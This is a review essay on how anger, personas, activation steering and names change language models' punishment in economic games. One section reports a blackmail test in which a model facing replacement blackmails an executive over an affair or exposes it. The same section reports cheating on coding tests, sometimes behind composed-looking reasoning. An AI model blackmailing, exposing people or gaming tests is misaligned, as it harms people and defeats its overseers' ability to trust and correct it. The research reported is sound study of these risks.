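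The models then played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money over time because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 per draw but make money over time. A good player gradually switches to the $50 decks.

Anger did not reliably change how well the four small open models played on average, but it affected some models in some set-ups. After a bad start, angry GPT-oss-20b was slower to switch to the better decks. Angry Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier than usual in the simplest set-up, whereas angry GPT-oss-20b settled later. Because the effects reversed between models, they don't suggest that anger has a general influence.

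The gambling task has no other player to blame or punish, so the study can't show whether anger increases retaliation, and its null result doesn't contradict the ultimatum findings. The result is more informative when compared with *Sparks of Rationality*, which also used gambles. In that study, explicit instructions to act angry made Qwen3-4B accept more gambles, even ones with a lower expected payoff than the safe option. Ho and colleagues tested a version of the same model without naming the emotion and found no reliable change in its overall play.

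That contrast fits the idea that the emotion label causes much of the effect, but the tasks differ too much to settle it. One is a single gamble with stated odds, while the other requires the player to learn the odds from experience. A direct test would use Ho and colleagues' scenes, which don't name the emotion, in the ultimatum game and compare how often the model rejects low and generous offers.

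## Do emotions a model reports or carries internally change what it punishes?

Asking a language model how it feels about an unfair split usually makes it punish more. Steering its activations toward an emotion can also change its choices, although in small models a random change to the activations has about as large an effect. Neither method gives clear evidence that the model punishes out of an emotion of its own, though both avoid the main weakness of anger prompts, which give the model a word to act out.

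### Observers who punish nearly every unfair split

Liu and colleagues ran the largest self-report test, using their game in which an observer can spend up to 9 of its 10 points to punish an unfair divider. They ran 4,068 agents, 1,017 on each of four models, and compared them with 1,159 people across two studies.

In the main study, people punished in 35% of trials, compared with 68% for o3-mini, 79% for DeepSeek-R1, 82% for DeepSeek-V3 and 86% for GPT-3.5. Fifty of the sixty trials had an unfair split, so an observer that punished every unfair split, however many points it had to give up, and no fair one would punish in 83% of trials. Both DeepSeek models come close to that rate. GPT-3.5 exceeds it, so it must have punished some people who split the points equally.

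Adding up the coefficients of the researchers' regression gives the punishment rate for each split and price:

| Observer | 15:15, free | 16:14, free | 16:14, costs 9 | 20:10, free | 20:10, costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 39% | 9% | 84% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 70% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 99% | 35% | 100% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 98% | 85% | 99% | 90% |

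People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as they had to give up more points to punish. DeepSeek-V3 never punished an equal split when punishing took no points, but once a split was unfair at all, its punishment depended little on how unfair the split was or how many points it had to give up. In 92% of trials, it gave up nine of its ten points to punish someone who had kept 16 points instead of 15. GPT-3.5 punished a 16:14 split more often when it had to give up many points than when it had to give up none, which is hard to explain.

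Liu and colleagues describe the models as almost all-or-none punishers with little sensitivity to cost. That description fits DeepSeek-V3 well but o3-mini much less. As the cost of punishing rose, o3-mini's punishment of 16:14 splits fell from 99% to 35%, a bigger drop than people showed. It looks insensitive to cost only when the split is very unfair.

The wording of the rules may also have contributed to the jump between 15:15 and 16:14. The system prompt stated that giving the other player exactly 15 may indicate a fair distribution and that other allocations "are not absolutely fair." A model trained to follow instructions could easily treat this as a rule about whom to punish. People read similar instructions and were still lenient about a 16:14 split, so the wording can't fully explain the jump. The researchers suspect a "correct-answer" bias, in which the models apply a learned rule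 that unfairness deserves punishment.

### Asking for a feeling before the decision

In the main study, observers rated their feelings after seeing the split and again after deciding. They gave one number from −100 (very negative) to +100 (very positive) and another for intensity. People's feelings about unfair splits were close to neutral on average, at about −4, while DeepSeek-R1's ratings averaged about −52.

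The ratings also predicted punishment better for the models than for people, except for GPT-3.5. Among unfair splits, the correlation between how positive the first rating was and how often the observer punished was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's ratings were negative even after equal splits.

These correlations are hard to compare because people gave their first rating of their feelings before they learned the price of punishing. The models received the split and the price together, then wrote their ratings and their choice on a single line. In three of the four models, the first rating became more negative as the price rose, which shouldn't happen if it measured only a reaction to the split. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also reason before they write that line, so they may have chosen to punish first and then picked a rating to match,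 which would make the correlation very strong.

Correlation alone couldn't show whether emotions change punishment, so Liu and colleagues ran the game again without the questions about feelings. Asking the questions roughly doubled the odds that people and o3-mini would punish. The odds rose more for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and even more for GPT-3.5.

The researchers had a good control for people, in which a separate group solved simple sums and clicked on the answers in a grid like the one used for emotions. The sums did not change how often this group punished, so the effect doesn't come from clicking on grids. No model did the sums, so the model results lack this control.

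That gap matters because a language model's self-report becomes part of the text it is continuing. Without the questions, the model had to output only its choice, but with them it first wrote two numbers. A model that has just written a feeling of −60 is likely to continue with a choice that fits. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which don't reason before answering, showed the largest effects, as one would expect if part of the effect came from writing anything at all before the choice. Having the models do the sums would be an easy way to test this.

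The self-report prompt also included a sample answer to show the format, in which an observer rates their mood at −33, chooses to punish, and then rates it at +24. Liu and colleagues found that people and every model except GPT-3.5 reported a bigger improvement in mood after punishing than after accepting. The prompt without the self-report questions also used punishment as its sample choice, so the sample is unlikely to explain the whole rise in punishment. It could well explain some of the pattern in reported mood.

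The models could have merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from training text, although the researchers argue that their experiment rules this out. People often write about how outraged they are and then describe what they did about it. A model that learned from such text would punish more after describing outrage, whether or not it had anything like an emotion.

In people, the influence of emotion on punishment weakened as the price of punishing rose, but in o3-mini it tripled between low and high prices. The researchers interpret this as a failure to let cost restrain emotion, but the increase may be partly an artifact. When punishment was free, o3-mini punished practically every unfair split, so a more negative emotion rating could hardly predict more punishment. At high prices its choices varied, so the rating could predict them.

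### Whose feelings does the model report?

Liu and colleagues contrast their method with prompts that tell a model it is angry. They treat the ratings as evidence of the model's own emotion-like states, but the personas make that interpretation hard to accept.

Each persona is based on a real participant. One is a 26-year-old man from Wuxi, China, whose profile lists his scores for autistic traits, depression, sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity. His emotional reactivity score is 33, against an average of about 62, with a note that higher scores mean stronger reactions. The researchers added an instruction to "completely forget that you are an AI model" and be this participant. GPT-3.5 initially refused more than 90% of requests, so they also gave it a message describing it as a fictional human participant.

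A model that follows these instructions reports the feelings it expects this man to have, and his profile is full of information about emotions. Aher and colleagues measured a similar prediction about a character when they had a model predict whether Ms. Huang would accept $4.

The comparison without personas is therefore more informative about the models themselves. Removing the personas changed the punishment rates of GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 by about one percentage point or less, but raised o3-mini's from 68% to 75% and DeepSeek-R1's from 79% to 83%. So the personas aren't what makes these models punish so much. If anything, they slightly reduce punishment by the two reasoning models.

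Personas do affect how much the reported emotions seem to matter. The researchers trained a classifier to predict each observer's choices from the unfairness of the split, the price and the two emotion ratings, then calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions. For o3-mini, the emotion ratings accounted for 65% of the total and the price for 27% with personas, compared with 41% and 44% without them. The paper's main claim, that models put emotion ahead of cost, therefore doesn't hold for o3-mini without personas, though it does for DeepSeek-R1, where emotion still outweighed price by 51% to 27%.

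DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contains a further hint that emotion affects punishment. Traces that ended in punishment had more words associated with anger and disgust than traces that ended in acceptance. After punishing in one trial, the model also used more negative language in the next and was then more likely to punish again, even though each trial involved new strangers. People did not escalate this way. But the prompt asked the model to report its emotions, so it is unsurprising that its reasoning dwelt on them. An argument for punishing someone will also use harsher words than an argument for leaving them alone.

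### Emotion in the prompt and emotion in the activations

Activation steering needs neither a persona nor a question about feelings. *Sparks of Rationality* compares it with emotional prompts, mostly on Qwen3-4B. The researchers varied the strength of a prompt by changing its wording, and the strength of steering by changing the size of the vector they added.

The strength of a prompt's effect was hard to control. Even mild wording could push the model to an extreme, and softening it further did not reliably help. In one test, the model could accept or reject gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum and losing another. With fear in the prompt, it rejected every gamble, so the researchers could not estimate how much fear had increased its dislike of losses. When they used a steering vector for fear instead, the model required a minimum gain before risking any loss, but its choices still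 depended on the amounts. In a related test with sure payments and lotteries, increasing the size of the steering vector gradually made the model more cautious. However, steering had smaller effects than prompting, and they appeared less reliably across tasks.

The two methods also affected the model's reasoning differently. With an emotional prompt, the model reasoned calmly about the emotion, for example that the user wants fear and a fearful person avoids gambles, so it should avoid the gamble. With steering, the reasoning itself began to sound frightened. The researchers call the first "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking." The first fits the earlier evidence that models told they are angry act out the word.

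Sadness and disgust both raised rejections in the ultimatum test, in which Qwen3-4B played the responder. The test used pots of $5 to $15 and every whole-dollar offer below half, for a total of 47 splits. In published experiments with humans, sad people also reject more unfair offers than people in a neutral mood, and disgust raises rejections too.

However, none of the 47 offers was fair, so it is unclear whether sadness made Qwen3-4B harsher toward stingy proposers or more likely to reject any offer. GPT-3.5 with an anger prompt rejected good and bad offers alike, and in this design the same behavior would look like punishment of unfairness. A few equal or generous offers would have distinguished the two explanations.

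The researchers suggest that emotional prompts encourage a model to theorize about how an emotion should influence a choice, whereas steering is closer to simulating the emotion. The difference may be smaller, because a vector that represents sadness may also carry what the model has learned about how sad people behave, including in bargaining experiments.

For anger, the closest evidence on punishment comes from short legal cases in which models rated how much to blame and punish someone. Steering toward anger tended to raise both ratings when models reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the effect shrank or disappeared, and in some models it reversed. The Olmo 3 models responded weakly or inconsistently to emotional prompts but shifted considerably under steering, so a model that resists one method may not resist the other.

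One result from the same study makes the anger vector harder to interpret. In human experiments, angry people give less to welfare recipients, but Qwen3-4B gave more when the researchers steered it toward anger. They suggest that the vector may mix anger at a person with moral outrage on someone's behalf. If so, harsher punishment under this vector could come from sympathy for the victim as easily as from hostility toward the offender.

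### A random push moves choices just as far

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered 23 models of up to about 4 billion parameters. They derived steering directions for anger, happiness, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise from the models' activations on descriptions of real events that had made people feel each emotion. The models made decisions in seven kinds of game, presented as episodes from the board game Diplomacy, situations from the video game StarCraft II, or scenes from various jobs.

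The researchers measured two things. Drift is how far steering moved a decision away from the unsteered one, as a share of the possible range:

drift = average of |y(emotion) − y(neutral)| / R

Here y is the decision and R is the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. When there are only two answers, such as accept and reject, drift is simply the share of decisions that flipped. Aligned drift also takes direction into account:

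aligned drift = average of d × (y(emotion) − y(neutral)) / R

The value of d is +1 or −1 depending on which way experiments with people suggest the emotion should push the decision, and 0 where they suggest no effect. If half of the changes go in the direction suggested by the human experiments and half go the opposite way, aligned drift is zero however large the drift is.

As ultimatum responders, some models changed their decisions in a fairly human way. With step-by-step reasoning, Zamba2-2.7B had a drift of 0.48 and an aligned drift of 0.34, so most of its changes went in the expected direction. Gemma-3-1B had a drift of 0.34 and an aligned drift of −0.04, so steering altered many of its decisions without any human-like pattern. These figures average over all six emotions, including happiness, so they don't isolate the effect of anger.

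The escalation game is a version of the dollar auction, in which bidders compete for a prize and the loser also pays. Players can end up bidding more than the prize is worth because they don't want to quit with a loss. Human studies suggest that anger makes people persist longer, which can hurt both sides. Steering changed many decisions in this game, with drifts from 0.17 to 0.45 when the models reasoned step by step. But aligned drift was close to zero in nearly every model and never above 0.07.

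The study's most important comparison is with a random vector, which represents no emotion. With step-by-step reasoning, the random vector moved decisions slightly further than the emotion vectors did in all 23 models. For Llama-3.2-1B, average drift was 0.40 with the random vector and 0.39 with the emotion vectors. The effects differed in direction, as aligned drift stayed between −0.004 and 0.008 with the random vector but reached an average of up to 0.07 with the emotion vectors.

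Disturbing a small model's activations in any direction can flip many of its decisions, so a change in behavior after "anger" steering is not by itself evidence that anger played a role. The evidence for an emotional effect is a modest tendency for decisions to shift in the same direction as people's, which was clearest for ultimatum responders and absent in several model families. Studies of steering and punishment should routinely include a random vector for comparison.

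Lin and colleagues also checked whether steering changed the emotion a model reported. They steered Qwen2.5 models at one layer at a time and asked them to choose a word for their current emotion. At a strength of 1, the anger direction made "anger" the top answer at 20 of 88 layers. The directions for sadness, fear, disgust and surprise didn't make their own word the top answer at any layer. In the games, they used strengths from 0.6 to 1.5 but steered about a third of the layers at once, so the steering was stronger overall. Even so, it seems quite possible for steering to change a small model's behavior without changing the emotion it reports.

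Step-by-step reasoning increased drift in 18 of the 23 models, and in the Qwen3 models longer reasoning went with larger changes. *Sparks of Rationality* similarly found that emotions shifted decisions more reliably when models reasoned. One possible explanation is that an early bias builds on itself more in a longer chain of reasoning.

### Blackmail and exposure

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model than any in the small-model study. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns common in neutral text.

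These vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to dangerous levels, even though only a number in the prompt changes. The "angry" vector becomes active when a user wants help increasing engagement among young, low-income people who spend heavily. It therefore seems to respond to wrongdoing against third parties, the kind of situation Liu and colleagues put their observers in.

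Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting behavior "functional emotions" and make no claim that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state in its activations. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, so they can represent a fictional character's anger in one sentence and the assistant's calm in the next. The model can still track who was angry by attending to earlier parts of the conversation.

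Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes the effects of steering in a blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does.

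Steering toward desperation raised the blackmail rate, and steering toward calm lowered it. A general disturbance of the kind that random vectors cause in small models would not easily explain these opposite effects. Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company.

If Alex, the model, threatens to reveal the affair unless the executive cancels its replacement, the executive may give in and Alex may stay in use. Revealing the affair hurts the executive but leaves him no reason to help Alex.

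Exposure is much closer to retaliation than blackmail is. A blackmailer threatens harm to get something and would rather not carry it out. The model that tells everyone causes the harm and gains nothing, much like a responder who turns down 20 tokens so that the proposer loses 80. Moderate anger thus seems to have made the model more willing to threaten, while strong anger made it cause the harm without threatening first. A simple count of harmful actions would miss this change because it would count blackmail and exposure together.

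The ultimatum game and the third-party punishment game can show whether an emotion changes how readily a model punishes, but not how readily it threatens to. In their usual forms, neither game lets the punisher make a threat before the other player moves. An emotion that made a model more inclined to threaten, but no more inclined to follow through, would leave its rejection rate in the ultimatum game unchanged.

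The exposures do not establish that the model was taking revenge. A model might reveal an affair on the grounds that the company ought to know about an executive's conduct. Very strong steering might also damage its ability to plan, causing it to waste its leverage by mistake. And the model was playing Alex throughout, so the anger may belong to that character, just as the feelings in the punishment game may belong to the character of a man from Wuxi.

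A separate test, using coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, shows why it is risky to rely on a model's account of its emotions. Anthropic reports that steering away from calm increased cheating and filled the model's text with outbursts in capital letters. Steering toward desperation increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning looked composed and methodical. If anger can work the same way, a model could punish out of anger while reporting that it feels fine.

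## Do assigned personalities change willingness to punish?

Giving a language model a selfish personality reliably makes it offer less in the ultimatum game. The same personality has a much weaker average effect on whether the model rejects unfair offers, raising rejections in some models and lowering them in others. A fair-minded personality seems to make models reject more unfair offers, and an agreeable one fewer.

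### Seventeen models with a "dark" personality

*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) reports over 400,000 decisions by 17 open models with between 1 and 20 billion parameters. Each prompt assigned the model one of five levels of the "dark factor of personality", or D, a psychological measure of what traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism have in common. The description of the lowest level, D1, includes the sentence "You rarely act in ways that harm others." The D5 prompt describes someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests, feels entitled to succeed and may even enjoy other people's suffering.

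The models divided €40. As proposers, they could offer €20 or €8. As responders, they were always offered €8. Each model played each role 1,000 times per level at each of two temperatures, and temperature made almost no difference.

| Persona | Proposers offering an equal split | Responders accepting €8 of €40 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 (least selfish) | 91% | 69% |
| D2 | 77% | about 78% |
| D3 | 42% | 92% |
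| D4 | about 18% | 86% |
| D5 (most selfish) | 17% | 75% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the averages over all five levels.)

All 17 models made fewer fair proposals with selfish personas. Acceptance rose until D3, then fell, ending only about six points above where it started.

Acceptance rates differed widely between models. Five accepted the €8 at every level. Another five rejected it more than half the time at D1. One of these, an uncensored version of Llama 2, accepted only 20% of offers overall. Qwen 2.5 mostly accepted at the lower levels and mostly rejected at D4. Because every responder faced the same unfair offer, the experiment can't show whether the frequent rejecters were punishing unfairness or would also have rejected an equal split.

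The journal version, *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much of the variation in choices comes from each source. The assigned level of D accounted for 37% of the variation among proposers but only 4% among responders. Among responders, the choice of model accounted for 42%, and the interaction between persona and model for another 26%, which means that the same persona affected different models differently. Personas therefore did influence rejections, but inconsistently, so averaging across models hides much of the effect.

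Ferraz and colleagues also collected 800 decisions from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and found that these models were even more all-or-nothing than the open ones.

### Do selfish people accept or reject unfair offers?

Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about how people high in D behave. In their introduction, they claim that these people are more willing to accept an unfair offer, and they predict the same for the models. In their results section, they describe these people as more punitive. Both statements refer to the same human data, from Hilbig and Thielmann (2025), in *Toward a (more) parsimonious account of the link between 'dark' personality*.

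The results section is right that people high in D reject unfair offers more often. Hilbig and Thielmann coded acceptance as the prosocial choice and found that higher D went with fewer prosocial choices in all of their games. For ultimatum responders, the odds ratio was 0.40, meaning that each standard deviation increase in D multiplies the odds of accepting by 0.40. An 80% chance of accepting (odds of 4 to 1) would drop to about 62%. The contradiction probably comes from misreading this ratio as an increase in acceptance.

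For the models, the odds ratio was 1.20, which would raise an 80% chance of accepting to about 83%. On average, the models moved slightly in the opposite direction from people.

The psychological definition of D includes malevolently harming others as well as pursuing one's own gain, which could explain why selfish people turn down free money. A responder motivated only by greed would take the €8, but a spiteful one would give it up so that the proposer loses €32. To separate the two motives, Hilbig and Thielmann also used a game in which responders can destroy the proposer's money without losing any of their own. People high in D retaliated more in this game too, as one would expect if spite explains their rejections. But all the games were hypothetical, and greed might matter more with real money at stake.

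A more fundamental problem with comparing models and people is that the persona descriptions leave out the part of D that matters most for retaliation. People received their D scores from a 70-item questionnaire that includes the item "I tend to forgive the wrongs I have suffered". Agreeing with it lowers the score, so a high score partly reflects a tendency to hold grudges. The persona descriptions cover selfishness, manipulation and harming others for gain, but they don't mention forgiveness, revenge or how to react to mistreatment. The rest of the prompt describes D as putting one's own utility first, so taking the €8 is a sensible way for a model to follow its instructions.

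The wording might also explain why acceptance peaked at D3. The D1 description puts fairness above personal gain, which is a good reason to reject an unfair offer. The D5 description includes entitlement and pleasure in suffering, which give a reason to reject out of spite. The D3 description balances the model's interests against other people's and gives neither reason. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the drop after D3 may instead come from safety training that makes the model resist extremely selfish personas. That seems less likely, since accepting €8 harms nobody, but their results don't rule it out.

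### Do clear incentives drown out personality?

Ferraz and colleagues explain the difference between proposers and responders with the idea from personality psychology that personality matters most in ambiguous situations. A proposer has to guess what the other player will accept, so personality can influence the choice, whereas a responder knows the choice is between €8 and nothing.

The human data fit this explanation poorly. People also knew exactly what they would get as responders, yet D was more strongly related to their choices in that role. From the lowest to the highest of five bands of D scores, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points, while fair proposals fell by 56.

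A second experiment in the journal version also counts against the explanation that clear incentives suppress personality. The researchers reran five of the models with prompts that spelled out what each level of D implies for payoffs in each role. If the explanation were right, this should have weakened personality's effect on responders, but the correlation between D and acceptance became stronger and changed direction, from −0.29 to +0.46.

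Ferraz and colleagues regard this result as consistent with their explanation, because the new prompts framed acceptance as the choice that maximizes utility. But it suggests to me—

though other readings are possible—that the original persona was the ambiguous part. It left open whether a ruthless person would take the €8 or punish the proposer, and the new prompts settled the question. They also moved all five models' acceptance rates further from the human ones.

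Differences between the original prompts for the two roles could produce the gap on their own. The proposer's prompt ends with a sample answer in which a low D score leads to the equal split, which strongly suggests that a high score should lead to the unequal one. The responder's prompt has no sample answer. It also instructs the model to consider how personality might "subtly" influence its choice, a word the proposer's prompt doesn't use. Rerunning both roles with matching prompts would be an easy way to check this.

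Another weakness is that the experiment used only one offer, €8, which is 20% of the total. Several models in other studies already accept offers of about that size without a persona. If a persona lowered the minimum offer a model accepts from 15% to 5%, the model would accept the €8 either way and the experiment would show no effect. Fan and colleagues stated the payoffs just as clearly but varied the offer, and their altruistic persona made Llama accept much lower offers. Clear incentives evidently don't prevent a persona from changing a responder's choices.

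Personality did change how the models justified their choices. Between D1 and D5, the share of justifications that mentioned "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, and the share that mentioned "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. Similar shifts appeared in both roles, even though responders' choices changed much less. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models adopt the language of a personality without the motivation behind it. This may be true, but the two personalities could also accept for different reasons, one to cooperate and the other to get the €8. The models wrote their justifications after stating their decisions, so the justifications couldn't have influenced the choices.

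### Agreeable personas accept more, fair ones may not

*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of offers and assigned traits from the Big Five, psychology's standard set of personality dimensions. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, played the responder in a game with $10 to divide. The prompt used adjectives to describe the responder's agreeableness or openness at one of nine levels, from "extremely low" to "extremely high". The researchers ran every combination of trait level and offer 50 times.

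They then fitted a simple regression to each model's answers:

acceptance = (effect of the trait level) + b × offer + constant

The regression estimates a separate effect for each of the nine levels of a trait, so it doesn't assume that acceptance rises or falls steadily with the trait. In all seven models, personas tended to accept offers more often if they were more agreeable and less often if they were more open. In the human study that the researchers used for comparison, both traits were associated with accepting unfair offers, so the models matched people on agreeableness but showed the opposite pattern on openness.

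The effects were steady only in GPT-4. In every other model, at least one step up in a trait moved acceptance against the overall trend, as in GPT-4o-mini between levels 5 and 7 of agreeableness. One small reversal in eight steps is enough to fail this test, and some reversals may be noise. Still, replacing "high" with "very high" in a prompt can't be relied on to strengthen the effect.

The regression gives each trait level the same effect at every offer, so it can't distinguish a persona that punishes stingy proposers from one that is just more inclined to reject any offer.

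Together with the results on D, these findings suggest that "nice" personas don't all have the same effect on punishment. Agreeable personas accepted more unfair offers, as did Fan and colleagues' altruistic persona. The D1 persona is also nice, but its description emphasizes fairness, and it had the lowest acceptance rate of the five levels. A fair-minded person might feel obliged to reject an unfair offer that a kind person might let go. The studies used different models and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would be to give the same model a kind persona and a fair-minded one, and compare their rejections across the full range of offers.

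No persona in these studies affected rejections as consistently as the anger prompts did. Detailed personas also made little difference in Liu and colleagues' third-party punishment game.

### Steering a trait instead of describing it

Researchers use activation steering to try to change a model's personality without giving it a description to act out, but they often build the steering direction from such descriptions. For *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, researchers recorded a model's activations on prompts that assigned it "100%" or "0%" of a personality trait, and extracted the main direction in which the activations differed. They then added that direction to the activations of Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, while it played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas.

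This study directly measured the response to betrayal. Against opponents that moved at random, the unsteered model had a median retaliation rate of 1.00, where 1.00 means defecting in response to every defection. Steering toward agreeableness lowered this to 0.25 and raised the median forgiveness rate from 0 to 0.75. The forgiveness rate is how often the model cooperated when an opponent returned to cooperation after defecting.

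The results suggest that agreeableness steering made the model more cooperative in general, but no more or less responsive to betrayal. The unsteered model defected 100% of the time after the opponent defected, and also 100% of the time after the opponent had returned to cooperation. With steering, both figures were 25%. A gap between the two figures would indicate a response to the opponent's behavior, but the gap was zero with and without steering. The comparison is rough because the figures are medians over many games.

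Cooperating with an opponent that always defects only adds to a player's own prison time (the game's payoffs were years in prison), yet the agreeable model's median cooperation rate against such an opponent rose from 0 to 0.44. Two agreeable players together received 60% less prison time than two unsteered ones, but individual agreeable players did badly against opponents with other personalities.

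In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tried to steer how forgiving Qwen 2.5-7B is. They had the model answer moral dilemmas under instructions to be forgiving or unforgiving, then subtracted its average activations on the unforgiving answers from those on the forgiving ones. They tested the resulting vector in situations where another player had already behaved badly, including a costly punishment game. In that game, both players had received $25 from a shared pool, and the other player then took an extra $15. The model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15.

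Steering the model toward forgiveness made it sound more forgiving, as rated by another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, but made its choices in the punishment game less forgiving. The same happened in a trust game, in which the model could send up to $100 to a partner who had previously kept everything. The strongly steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and focus on what it could gain by investing.

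Punishing the other player doesn't necessarily contradict a model's forgiving language. The $15 penalty takes the other player from $40 back to the $25 they had before the theft, so a model could pay for it to put things right before moving on, rather than out of a grudge. But the result shows that forgiving language is poor evidence about whether a model will punish. Rating only the text would have suggested that the steering worked.

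Steering altruism was more successful. In the dictator game, the unsteered model gave away $15 of its $100 on average, and moderate steering raised this to as much as $55. The payoffs in this game are completely clear because the other player can't respond, so this result is further evidence against the idea that clear incentives suppress personality. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less predictable effects, and strong negative steering increased offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism in the model's activations.

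### Is steering more precise than prompting?

Fan and colleagues compared prompting and steering on the same model, which had to choose between a sure payment and a gamble. Prompts changed its choices abruptly. Calling the model "barely risky" had no effect, but calling it "slightly risky" made it gamble for very small rewards. Steering changed its choices more gradually.

Steering had a smaller advantage over prompting in the ultimatum game. The researchers showed the model six worked examples of responders reasoning about offers. Varying how many of those responders accepted moved the model's acceptance threshold between roughly 10 and 40 tokens out of 100, so prompts can also produce gradual changes. Steering with the researchers' probe covered thresholds from 30 to 60.

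The upper part of the probe's range is hard to interpret as retaliation. A responder with a threshold of 60 rejects an equal split and even offers that would give it more than the proposer. The researchers trained the probe to distinguish accepted offers from rejected ones, so it may partly represent a general tendency to say "reject". Being able to move the threshold smoothly is useful for controlling behavior, but it doesn't show that the underlying trait is altruism or a taste for punishment.

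Fan and colleagues also looked at which concepts were most active inside Llama during the game, using a tool that breaks activations into features with readable labels. The altruistic persona made the model more accepting, but the top features stayed much the same and concerned payoffs, cooperation and bargaining rather than altruism. When the researchers boosted an altruism feature directly, it became the most active one. Prompting and steering can therefore both make a model more accepting, but they affect its activations differently.

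### A vengeful persona in a repeated game

Most of these personas were selfish or kind, and none was specifically vengeful. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) included a vengeful one, Hugo Campos, a 27-year-old who had a harsh upbringing and retaliates if betrayed. Four small open models played him and 19 other personas in Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona.

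In each of 15 rounds, the players exchanged messages and then simultaneously chose to split or steal. The game used the payoffs from Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, with splitting as cooperation and stealing as defection. The 160 sessions cover each combination of persona, model and temperature (two settings) once, so Hugo has only eight sessions.

Both players split in about 74% of rounds. One player exploited the other in fewer than 11%, so both must have stolen in at least 15%. The rarest outcome was GPT-4.1 mini stealing from a persona that split. A vengeful persona therefore had few betrayals to avenge, so a high cooperation rate is weak evidence of how it would have reacted to one.

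Leon and colleagues define a retaliation rate that addresses this problem. Like Singh and colleagues, they look only at rounds that follow a betrayal and count stealing as retaliation and splitting as forgiveness.

However, they treat both rates as undefined for an agent that makes the same choice in every round. This is a mistake for measuring retaliation, because an agent that keeps splitting after a betrayal has a retaliation rate of zero. Leaving out such agents makes the group look more vengeful than it is.

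The researchers use these rates mainly to classify strategies, and they compare personas by how often they cooperate or exploit. On that basis, they put Hugo in a "reactive" group with four others, including a shy student who avoids conflict and an anxious researcher who fears hurting people. The group mostly cooperated, but the group's average can't show whether Hugo's vengeful persona worked.

The conversations offer some indirect evidence that some of the stealing was retaliation and some was greed. Agents talked about vengeance more often in rounds where both players stole, and when they had been exploited. When they stole from a cooperative opponent, they talked less about vengeance and more often about money or practical circumstances. But the prompt asked agents to explain their decisions through their character's life experience, so a character with a vengeful past had good reason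 to mention vengeance whatever motivated the choice.

As in the ultimatum game, behavior depended heavily on the model. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, even though their personas ranged from a forgiving woman to a profit-focused car salesman. The two Gemma models more often played strategies that punish betrayal, such as copying the opponent's last move or stealing for the rest of the game after one betrayal.

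A better test of the vengeful persona would use a scripted opponent that steals in fixed rounds and then returns to splitting. Hugo could play against it, and so could Lúcia Fernandes, another of the 20 personas, who still trusts people even though clients have cheated her. If the personas affect retaliation, Hugo should steal more often than Lúcia after the opponent steals, and the gap should be much smaller after the opponent splits.

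## Do names, gender and culture in the prompt change rejection rates?

Names and cultures in the prompt can change how often a language model rejects offers, but the changes often don't match how the people they refer to behave. Swapping the titles "Mr." and "Ms." changed one early GPT model's acceptance of a low offer by 40 percentage points, while switching between men's and women's names made almost no difference to Google's Gemma-7B. Prompts that listed real people's measured attitudes to fairness and punishment, along with their age and gender, produced the closest match to human responders.

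### Ten thousand pairs of names

Aher and colleagues introduced the method of changing names to simulate many different people. They took 500 surnames from US census data, 100 from each of five racial groups, and put "Mr." or "Ms." in front of each to get 1,000 characters. They matched every surname with five others, one from each group, and used all four combinations of titles, for a total of 10,000 pairs of proposer and responder. They ran the scene about Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang with each pair's names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, and recorded the probability the model gave to "accept".

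The experiment used five OpenAI models, all older than ChatGPT. The largest, whose acceptance curve resembled that of humans, nearly always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The two smallest accepted almost every offer, and the third rejected almost every offer. The fourth accepted an offer of nothing 60% of the time. Only the largest model's rejections looked anything like punishment, so it's the only one where an effect of names on retaliation would mean much.

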